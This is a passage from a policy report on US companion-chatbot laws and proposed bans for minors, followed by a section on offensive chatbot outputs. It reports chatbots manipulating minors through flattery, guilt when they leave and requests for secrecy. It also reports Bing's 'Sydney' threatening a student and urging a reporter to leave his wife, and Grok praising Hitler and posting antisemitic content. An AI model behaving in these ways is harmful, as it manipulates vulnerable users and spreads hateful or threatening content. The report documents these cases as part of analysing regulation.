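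California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that gives human-like replies and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. It exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or research. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because people also use it for other purposes.

### Washington and Oregon regulate the relationship

Washington and Oregon passed their laws in March 2026, keeping the notices and crisis referrals and adding rules on how chatbots may behave towards children. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which Governor Ferguson had requested, lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques", such as excessive praise meant to foster attachment and pleas for gifts to keep the relationship going. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) restricts rewards that keep a minor talking,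 including rewards given on a variable schedule. California's legislators had removed a similar rule from SB 243.

| | New York, 2025 | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Gives human-like replies and can meet social needs | Gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship | Nearly the same as New York |
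| Who must comply | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Notice to all users that it is not human | At the start (at most once a day) and every 3 hours | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start and every 3 hours | If a reasonable person would think it human |
| Crisis protocol | Detect and refer | Refer and prevent harmful content | Detect, refer and prevent harmful content; covers eating disorders | Detect, refer and prevent harmful content; further help if the user persists |
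| Extra rules for minors | None | AI notice; reminder and break prompt every 3 hours; limits on sexual images and on urging sexual conduct | Hourly notice; limits on sexual content and suggestive dialogue | AI notice; reminder and break prompt every 3 hours; limits on sexual content, feigned dependence and romance |
| Limits on design that prolongs use | None | None | Eight techniques, for minors | Rewards, and guilt when the user wants to leave, for minors |
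| Reporting | None | Published protocol; annual report to the state from July 2027 | Published protocol and yearly number of referrals | Published protocol; annual public report |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Private suits; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Consumer Protection Act, including private suits; no fixed sum | Private suits; damages as in California |
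| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

All four laws bind the operator, so a developer has no duties under them merely for training a model that another company uses in a companion app.

### One conversation with a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old opens a companion app in January 2027, when all four laws apply. The company knows she is a minor because she gave her real date of birth when she registered. All four states require the app to tell her that she is talking to an AI. California also requires the app to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

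Washington requires another notice at one o'clock and again at two. At three o'clock, all four states require one, and California and Oregon also require the app to suggest a break. If she stopped for lunch, the California timing is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) notes that the law does not explain how long a pause must be to restart the count.

State laws differ on chatbot characters that flirt with users. New York's 2025 law has no rule about this, and California's covers only sexual images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures against suggestive dialogue and romantic bonds with minors. Oregon's rule covers simulated romantic interest, but lists it among statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human. A company could therefore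 argue that the rule doesn't apply to a character that flirts while openly admitting it is an AI, though a court might answer that the legislature listed romance precisely because it leads people to believe they are talking to a human.

A girl might tell a companion chatbot that she has to go to dinner, and it might reply that it will be lonely without her. Of the four states, only Washington and Oregon require reasonable measures against this kind of appeal. Only Washington has a rule that addresses a chatbot asking her to keep their conversations from her parents.

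That night she writes that she wants to hurt herself. All four laws require the app to refer her to a crisis service. Oregon's, the most specific, requires it to give her the number and a link for the national 988 lifeline, though because she is under 25 it may offer a youth peer-support line instead. If she keeps expressing the same thoughts, the app must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices. The law doesn't define that term, so a company may not know whether it has to involve a person.

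The rules for minors may never apply to a minor who doesn't give her age. If she only mentions her ninth-grade homework, an Oregon operator probably has "reason to believe" that she is a minor, which is enough for Oregon's rules to apply. California's rules apply only if the operator knows that she is a minor. Washington's apply if the operator knows or if the chatbot is "directed to minors", which the law doesn't define.

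A user injured by a violation of California's or Oregon's companion chatbot law can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that Oregon does not define a violation, so several missed notices might count separately. Washington allows courts to triple damages under its Consumer Protection Act, but that act compensates private plaintiffs for injury to business or property. A user there could more easily recover money spent on gifts for the character than damages for distress. New York's 2025 law gives families no right to sue, so they would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

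### Counting the states

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a tracker's mid-year update, reported that twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026. It named only eleven: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California and New York had acted in 2025. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) listed the same eleven in June, when Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's decision. That bill became the twelfth law.

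Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, confirm that twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws as of 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California and New York have since each enacted a second law on chatbots and children, so the number of states is unchanged. Counts are higher if they include laws that cover only mental-health chatbots, such as those in Nevada, Utah and Illinois.

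The twelve laws are a small share of the bills legislators proposed. Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). Most of the unsuccessful bills failed in the legislatures, but Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a companion chatbot bill, HB 2311, in mid-2026. In November Governor Hochul of New York vetoed a broader bill that would have required all generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers. Legislators had introduced it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several of them (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). Hochul objected that the bill also covered artistic work and might violate free-speech protections.

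### What the companies asked for

In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska and found that all six resembled Oregon's law, with similar changes that favoured companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excused Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce them. Arizona's bill applied its protections for children only to an "account holder who is a minor", so they would not have covered a child who used a chatbot without an account.

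Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. This shows that Google had influence, but not that it wrote the template. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* gives an idea of what that is. It calls for a federal law that would require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards, and require referrals when users ask about self-harm. Oregon's law contains versions of all three, so a company with those preferences would naturally use it as a starting point for other bills.

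In support of the companies' changes, TechNet questioned the scope of the rules, asking whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews meets a user's "social needs" and whether one that remembers earlier questions can "sustain a relationship". It also warned that companies could be held liable in lawsuits for notices delayed by a glitch. At $1,000 each, late notices to 100,000 children would in theory cost $100 million, although every plaintiff would have to show an injury. TechNet preferred a single enforcer that could give companies guidance. Bagchi argued that no method of verifying that a user is a minor respects privacy. The Reason Foundation also warned in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that heightened duties towards known minors push operators towards age verification.

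Critics replied that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce such laws, and that operators can easily avoid knowing a user's age. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that weak laws would let legislators believe they had solved the problem. The companies' strongest argument seems to be privacy, since an operator can't treat children differently without working out which users are children. But that argument doesn't justify exempting a chatbot because it is part of a larger product, where a child in distress faces the same risk.

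Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's bill, said in KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026) that the sponsors had worked with technology companies to find rules the companies could reasonably implement. Montoya, a bereaved mother, urged the governor to veto the bill. She objected in the Miami Herald to its standard of "technically feasible" protections, which she thought left too much to the companies' judgement. Jodeh defended the bill, telling CBS News that it would at least protect children for a year while legislators worked on something stronger.

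Five of the six states now have chatbot laws, but not all of these laws follow the template. Colorado and Georgia go well beyond relying on children to volunteer their date of birth. Both require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, as Tobey and colleagues report, although Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexual content.

Legislators in other states also strengthened some provisions and weakened others. As introduced, Washington's bill protected minors only when the operator knew their age. The legislature later extended it to chatbots directed to minors, but softened a ban on manipulative techniques to a requirement for "reasonable measures" against them. Oregon's *SB 1546*, as introduced, had a far wider definition that included several alternative tests, one of which was whether a system's output could influence a person's behaviour.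 The final law requires a system to show all three relationship-building behaviours.

Late changes to California's SB 243 favoured operators. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) records that amendments in September 2025 replaced independent audits with self-reporting, removed reminders every three hours for users not known to be minors, and exempted many smart speakers and video games. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and said the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". TechNet still opposed the bill because its definition included general-purpose models and because it allowed families to sue.

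### Filters, prompts and retraining

As with the invented crisis-line statute, an operator can meet most of these duties without changing a model. A timer can produce the required notices. The operator may only have to switch off a notification to stop reminders that urge a child to come back for companionship. It can use the system prompt to forbid a character to claim to be human or to start a romance, and it can have a second model check each reply before the child sees it.

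Excessive praise is harder to control from outside the model. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model can flatter a user throughout a conversation without writing any single sentence that a filter would catch. Post-training is probably the best remedy, but Washington requires only "reasonable measures", and an operator that rents its model and can't retrain it could plausibly comply with a careful prompt and regular tests. Under rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August 2026, the adequacy of such measures would depend partly on how well a company tests, monitors and corrects its product.

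Connecticut's law focuses more on what a chatbot can do. According to Tobey and colleagues, a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A filter would still help a company comply, because the law applies to the finished chatbot and not the model inside it. But children find ways around filters, and once a company knows about these workarounds, a harmful reply becomes foreseeable. The company would then have more reason to retrain the model or keep minors out.

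New York's second law goes further. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) emphasised that the law was written by lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative system that provides ongoing, adaptive conversation. This includes general assistants, unless they can discuss only an exempt purpose such as customer service.

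The act prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for minors, including flattery or sycophancy, claims to feel emotions, personal opinions and encouragement of secrecy. It has no "reasonable measures" qualification, which Fox Rothschild identifies as a major difference from other states' laws. Before offering any of these features, an operator must use an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. The Business Council of New York State argued in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that the bill would effectively ban minors from using increasingly essential tools.

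That may overstate it, but full compliance would be difficult. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a teenager, and each violation can cost up to $25,000. One of the twelve prohibitions could also make chatbots less safe. It bars a chatbot from using what a minor revealed about their health or personal life in an earlier session. Read literally, this would stop ChatGPT from using OpenAI's safety notes about a teenager's earlier warning signs. Developers could comply with this rule by changing the chatbot's memory, but the ban on sycophancy gives them a strong reason to retrain the model. If they do, the ban's effect on training counts as indirect.

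California's chatbot rules moved closer to regulating model development in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed a law on risks to children. Levy reports that it requires chatbot developers to assess a model's risk to children, show how they tried to remove that risk and submit to an independent audit. Legislators had cut audits from SB 243 a year earlier. If developers must complete the assessment before release, the law counts as a condition on training on the four-grade scale, though a light one. The same package also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), which is purely a product rule.

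The remedies section of New York's second law poses the most direct threat to a trained model. It lets the attorney general ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of "any algorithm" trained on them. If a developer trained its next frontier model partly on chats in which children had used prohibited features, an order to destroy that model would refute the claim about frontier training. The attorney general would first have to show that the chats were unlawfully obtained. That is not obvious, because the act prohibits features, not the collection of chats. A judge might also hesitate to destroy a model worth billions of dollars over a tiny part of its data. A cautious developer could avoid the risk by leaving New York children's chats out of training, with little effect on the model's abilities.

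## Proposals to ban AI companions for minors and verify age

Most state laws on companion chatbots let minors use them under certain conditions. Some legislators thought those conditions were too weak and tried to stop minors from using the chatbots at all. California's legislature passed one such bill, AB 1064, in September 2025. A US Senate committee approved a federal ban, the GUARD Act, in April 2026, but neither bill has become law.

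### AB 1064 before and after its amendments

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. The bill initially regulated development. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, which would have barred developers from designing or coding companion chatbots for children that could foreseeably attempt therapy, manipulate a child into harmful behaviour or cause a harmful attachment. It would also have barred developers from knowingly or recklessly training such a product on a child's personal information without consent.

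Technology companies objected that the training rule was unworkable. Developers collect web pages in bulk and cannot review each one, and some of those pages certainly contain information about children, so a court might treat ordinary scraping as reckless. If a court had done so, the developer of a general assistant might have had to give up much of its web data. The rule was therefore a condition on training, in a bill that its supporters justified by citing children's deaths. If courts had enforced it that strictly, it could have been a counterexample to the claim that policy responses to AI harms did not reach frontier training.

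Legislators removed the training rule on 5 September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). They also dropped whistleblower protections and rules on other products, such as systems that assess a child's emotions. The governor made his decision five weeks later.

The final bill applied to operators. They could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour:

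1. encouraging self-harm, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating;
2. offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help;
3. encouraging crime or harm to others;
4. sexual interactions;
5. putting agreement with the user above accuracy or the child's safety;
6. maximising engagement at the expense of these safeguards.

From 2027, an operator would have had to treat users as children unless it had reasonably determined that they were not. The attorney general and injured children could have sued. The May version set a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

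The trade group CCIA (2025), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, led a coalition that asked Governor Newsom to veto AB 1064. Its arguments appear in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The coalition said the bill covered general-purpose models, and the legislature agreed in its analysis that the bill covered versions of ChatGPT that simulate a relationship. The coalition also said no such model could pass the bill's test. Weight-loss tips are harmless to most teenagers but may encourage one with an eating disorder, and a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real may not need an accurate answer.

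These examples are effective because the bill covered what a chatbot could do, however rarely it did it. A model that gives a dangerous reply once in a million conversations is still capable of giving one. Supporters could have answered that "foreseeably" excludes remote possibilities, but a company would have had to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court agreed.

The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 6 and the Assembly by 60 to 8. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, hours after signing SB 243, the milder chatbot law. He wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors, and that teenagers needed to learn how to use AI safely. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed an expensive lobbying campaign. Bauer-Kahan said in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill would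 still have allowed educational tools. The lobbying probably mattered, since the veto message and the industry made the same main argument. But the argument was reasonable, and Newsom could have reached it on his own. He promised a new bill, and the law on risks to children that he signed in September 2026 relies on assessments and audits instead of a ban.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing where Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified, sponsored the federal ban. The bill's substitute text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), defines an "artificial intelligence chatbot" as any service that takes open-ended input and produces replies that are not fully predetermined. The definition excludes bots that can discuss only a narrow topic, such as an airline's booking assistant.

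An "AI companion" is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by showing lasting affection, by responding to a user's emotional disclosures, or by presenting a persistent persona and claiming to be a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. Replika and Character.AI clearly qualify.

ChatGPT is harder to classify. It is acting as a chatbot if a 16-year-old asks it only about chemistry, but it may be a companion if she describes a painful breakup and it comforts her over several evenings. The classification can depend on the conversation, and a company can't know in advance which conversations its users will start. A cautious company would have to verify every user's age or make the assistant more distant with unverified users.

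The ban and the age checks would apply only to companions, so people who use other chatbots would not have to prove their age. Companion operators would have to require an account, freeze all existing accounts on the day the law took effect, and restore each one only after its user proved they were an adult. They would also have to repeat the check periodically and refuse anyone they identified as a minor. Adults would have to prove their age too, because operators cannot identify minors without checking everyone.

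The bill would also require all chatbots to disclose at the start of a conversation that they are not human, and would bar them from posing as doctors, therapists or other licensed professionals. It would create two federal crimes. A company would commit the first by offering a chatbot to the public while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. Each offence would carry a maximum fine of $250,000 and no prison term.

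The US attorney general could bring a civil case seeking $250,000 for each violation of the rules on age checks, access or disclosure. A company that knowingly left 1,000 minors on a companion app could in theory owe $250 million. State attorneys general could seek court orders but not fines. States could keep their own laws if those were at least as protective.

Like the state laws, the bill applies to anyone who offers a chatbot to consumers. It does not regulate training, and it bars the attorney general from issuing regulations on AI development that go beyond the duties in the bill.

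The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. It was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate in late June, and there is no sign of one since. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Legislators often attach stalled bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version included a measure by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin to let abuse victims sue online platforms. The article does not mention the GUARD Act among the measures that senators hoped to pass that way.

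### Parental control instead of a ban

Several rival bills would let minors use chatbots under supervision. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. Its main provision is the "family account", which would let a parent see how a child uses a chatbot, limit the time spent on it, and switch off notifications and rewards. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* describes family accounts as a requirement for children under 13. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account and would start with the most protective settings. If a child on a family account expressed suicidal thoughts, the company would have to notify the parents and refer the child to a crisis service.

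The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. Most of it concerns social media and games. The chatbot rules that a House committee advanced in March were light, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. They would require companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI and to suggest a break after three hours, and would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The House-passed version also calls for parental controls on chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

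On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and a study of AI toys. It also approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a legal duty to prevent certain harms to minors. The House had left that duty out of its package, and Senator Marsha Blackburn called the House version "toothless", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The chambers' disagreement over social media therefore also affects the chatbot rules.

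| Federal bill | Rule for minors | Role of parents | Furthest stage known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No access to AI companions | None | Senate committee, April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Access with protective default settings | Consent and oversight | Senate committee, August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | No advertising; 30-day limit on chatbot memory | May extend the memory limit | Senate committee, August 2026 |
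| KIDS Act | Access with disclosures, break reminders and safeguards | Controls on use | House, June 2026 |

The memory limit caused the sharpest argument in August. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period because a chatbot that remembers earlier lessons is a better language tutor. Markey feared that without a limit, a company would keep a permanent record of what children had confided. The committee kept 30 days as the default and let parents extend it.

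Senators kept proposing similar bills over the summer. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced one in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Because the bills take so many different approaches, senators can support action on chatbots without agreeing on a ban.

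### How age checks work and fail

Under the GUARD Act, a company can verify a user's age with a government identity document, or with age information from a bank, an app store or a device's operating system if it comes from such a document. The company can also use any other "commercially reasonable" method, which could include software that estimates age from a selfie, the kind of check OpenAI bought from Yoti in Italy. The company cannot rely on a date of birth that the user types in.

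Each method has different weaknesses. A document is accurate about its owner, but a teenager can borrow a parent's card, and some adults have no document or refuse to upload one. Device signals are convenient, but they describe the person who set up the device, who may not be the person using it. Face estimates need no document, but they can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A company can catch more minors by asking everyone who looks under 25 for more proof of age, but this also affects many more adults.

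A hypothetical app shows how these errors add up. It has 10 million users, 10% of whom are minors. Its age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Users | Flagged as minors | Passed as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 9,000,000 | 450,000 | 8,550,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,350,000 | 8,650,000 |

The check misses 100,000 minors, and a third of the people it flags are adults. That fraction is higher on services where minors make up a smaller share of users. If they made up only 2%, the same check would flag 180,000 minors and 490,000 adults, so almost three quarters of those flagged would be adults.

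A company can let people it has flagged appeal with a document, which corrects many of the errors but brings back the privacy problem. The GUARD Act requires "reasonable certainty" but sets no maximum error rate, and it bans access only for users the check identifies as minors. Missing the 100,000 minors in the example would probably not put the company in breach if a court considered its method reasonable.

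Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms, though not chatbots, to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Most children have found ways around the rule, according to Techdirt's *protect the children*, a collection of posts on a site that strongly opposes such limits. In August 2026, France's Constitutional Council blocked a ban on social media for children under 15. An age limit can still help when children evade it, since some will comply and others will start later. But companion apps may be easier to replace than social networks, because a teenager doesn't need friends on the new app. A companion can run on a small, free model, as the Eliza chatbot did, and the operators least likely to check ages may also be the least careful about self-harm.

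In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) proposes a "child flag" instead. Parents would mark a child's account when they set up a device, and apps would have to check for the mark and block underage users from restricted content. Adults would not have to prove their age. But the flag would protect only children whose parents switch it on, and those parents may already be the most attentive. California adopted a related idea in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1043, a law on age signals for apps and online services (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

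### Speech, privacy and lost benefits

The main legal objection to the GUARD Act is that it restricts speech. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that courts would probably strike the bill down because it covers a great deal of lawful speech and singles out some kinds of conversation. Supporters of age checks can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In that June 2025 decision, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Cruz relied on the ruling in August when he spoke in support of a similar federal bill on pornography sites, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

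The Court reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that checking adults' ages burdens their speech only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the government can often pass. The same reasoning would support age checks for chatbots that offer sexual role-play. It gives much less support to a ban on companions that discuss school, grief or loneliness, because those conversations are not obscene for anyone. Minors also have free-speech rights, and in 2011 the Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to them.

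Hawley's bill seems to have been drafted with a free-speech challenge in mind. Its findings describe protecting children from AI companions as a "compelling governmental interest", which is part of the strict test courts apply when a law restricts speech because of its content. Those findings would not bind the courts, and the government would also have to show that milder rules would not work. That would be difficult because other senators have written a milder bill, the CHATBOT Act. A better defence might be that simulated affection is a product feature rather than an idea, much as Judge Conway separated an app's defects from its expression in the Garcia case. I think the bill's rules on sexual content have a fair chance of surviving in court, but its ban on companions is unlikely to.

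The privacy objection also applies to adults, who would have to link their identity to an app in which they may discuss their health, marriage or sexuality, and could be exposed by a leak. Under the GUARD Act, companies could collect only the data they need to verify age, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not share it, sell it or keep it longer than necessary. These rules are sensible, but the data could still be stolen while a company holds it.

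The KIDS Act does not require age checks for chatbots, but it could push companies towards them because it protects users whom a platform knows to be minors. Critics warned of the same effect from the state laws. Roll Call reports that Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects the Act to have this effect. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects that the government would prescribe how all parents supervise their teenagers. Notifying parents automatically also carries a danger, since some children are distressed because of their parents.

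Critics also point to benefits that minors would lose. ITIF says that companions can serve as tutors, coaches or a way to practise social skills, and that the GUARD Act allows no exception even when a parent consents. A ban also treats a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. Hawley replies that the bill bans children only from companions, not from all chatbots. That is persuasive for a homework assistant that stays on the subject, but less so for a general assistant that would have to stop responding when a student became upset. The evidence on both benefits and harms is too weak to decide the matter, so a legislator's view will depend largely on whether it seems worse to ban companions wrongly or to allow them wrongly.

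### Whether a ban would reach training

An operator could comply with the GUARD Act's ban by checking ages and closing minors' accounts, without altering a model. It might also use post-training to make a version for minors that avoids emotional conversations. The ban would then affect training indirectly at most.

The proposals could also affect frontier training through lost revenue. If the company in the illustrative example lost all 900,000 minors it caught and half of the 450,000 adults it wrongly flagged, and every user brought in the same amount of money, its revenue would fall by about 11%. If it took the whole loss out of its spending on chips, and that spending would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for the industry, the spending would reach any given level about seven weeks late.

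The freeze on existing accounts could have a larger effect. If 30% of adults did not verify their age, the company would lose 36% of its users, and the delay would be nearly six months. A delay that long at a leading developer would noticeably affect frontier training. But such a company could simply remove companion features from its main assistant and offer them only to verified adults. The leading developers also sell to businesses, and a ban for minors would not affect those sales. The heaviest losses would fall on companies such as Luka that sell little except companionship and don't train frontier models.

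The Youth AI Privacy Act contains no ban, but it would affect training more directly. Broadband Breakfast reports that privacy groups supported it partly because it limits the use of minors' personal data to train models. That limit would be a condition on training, like the rule that California's legislators removed from AB 1064. It would restrict training only slightly if it covered only what minors tell a chatbot, because a developer could leave those conversations out and still train on those of adults, who make up nine tenths of the users in the example.

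## Offensive outbursts and Grok's sexualised images

Chatbots have publicly produced threats, absurd history and, in July 2025, praise for Hitler. Such offensive output drew the weakest legal response of any AI harm from 2023 to 2025. The praise for Hitler came from Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. By contrast, when Grok was undressing real people in photographs less than six months later, governments in Asia, Europe and North America acted within weeks.

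### Bing and Gemini

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to early users on 7 February 2023. In long conversations it called itself Sydney, threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions, and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft had found that long exchanges confused the model, so on 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty a day. No regulator is known to have acted. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released under its own name the next month.

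A year later, Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers of 1943 and America's founders as people of various races. On 22 February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It said it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google restored the feature that August with a new image model.

Two governments responded to Gemini. India's objected to a written answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March 2024 it advised large platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to the public. That would have made release conditional on official approval, which goes further than almost any other response to AI harm. It was unclear whether the advisory was binding. Companies and investors protested, and the government dropped the permission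 requirement two weeks later.

The American response came much later and applied only to government purchases. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. His order mentioned a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, but it did not mention Grok, which had praised Hitler fifteen days before he signed it. A vendor could largely comply by disclosing its system prompt and similar documents. The order's effect on training is indirect at most on the four-grade scale.

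### What Grok posted in July 2025

xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had complained that Grok was too politically correct, and on 4 July he announced that it had improved significantly. That weekend, xAI changed the instructions it publishes for the chatbot. xAI now told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The full instruction also required such claims to be well substantiated.

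A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, it was an update to code that fed Grok outdated instructions. The instructions were to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok could therefore answer an extremist's post with a public extremist reply from its own account.

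The next day Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", used an antisemitic catchphrase about Jewish surnames, and called itself "MechaHitler". It also wrote violent posts. xAI deleted many of the posts and temporarily limited Grok to replying with images, according to PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025). The faulty update had been active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. xAI then removed the code, added safeguards and promised to publish the new system prompt, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*.

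xAI and its owner gave different explanations. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, a claim quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). But on 12 July, the day the apology circulated, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post). Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had guessed before the apology that a real fix would require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

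The two explanations are compatible. The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the worst posts began after the update and stopped once the company intervened. But a model does not learn antisemitic catchphrases from an instruction to match a user's tone, so Grok must have learned them in training. Whether the fault lay in the prompt or the training would have mattered to a regulator, because editing a prompt takes minutes, while cleaning the training data is part of developing a model. Musk said xAI would choose the data for its next foundation model more carefully. No authority had asked for that, and xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the posts.

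### A blocked list of posts and a defence contract

Turkey acted first, on 9 July. Grok had posted insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, all of which can be crimes there. A court in Ankara ordered a block on about fifty posts, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Grok stayed available, although some outlets reported that Turkey had banned it.

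On the same day, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission for abusing Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It said it was in contact with X, but it does not seem to have opened a case about the July posts. It fined X €120 million that December, but the fine was for blue checkmarks that could mislead users (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is contesting the fine with the support of the US Justice Department.

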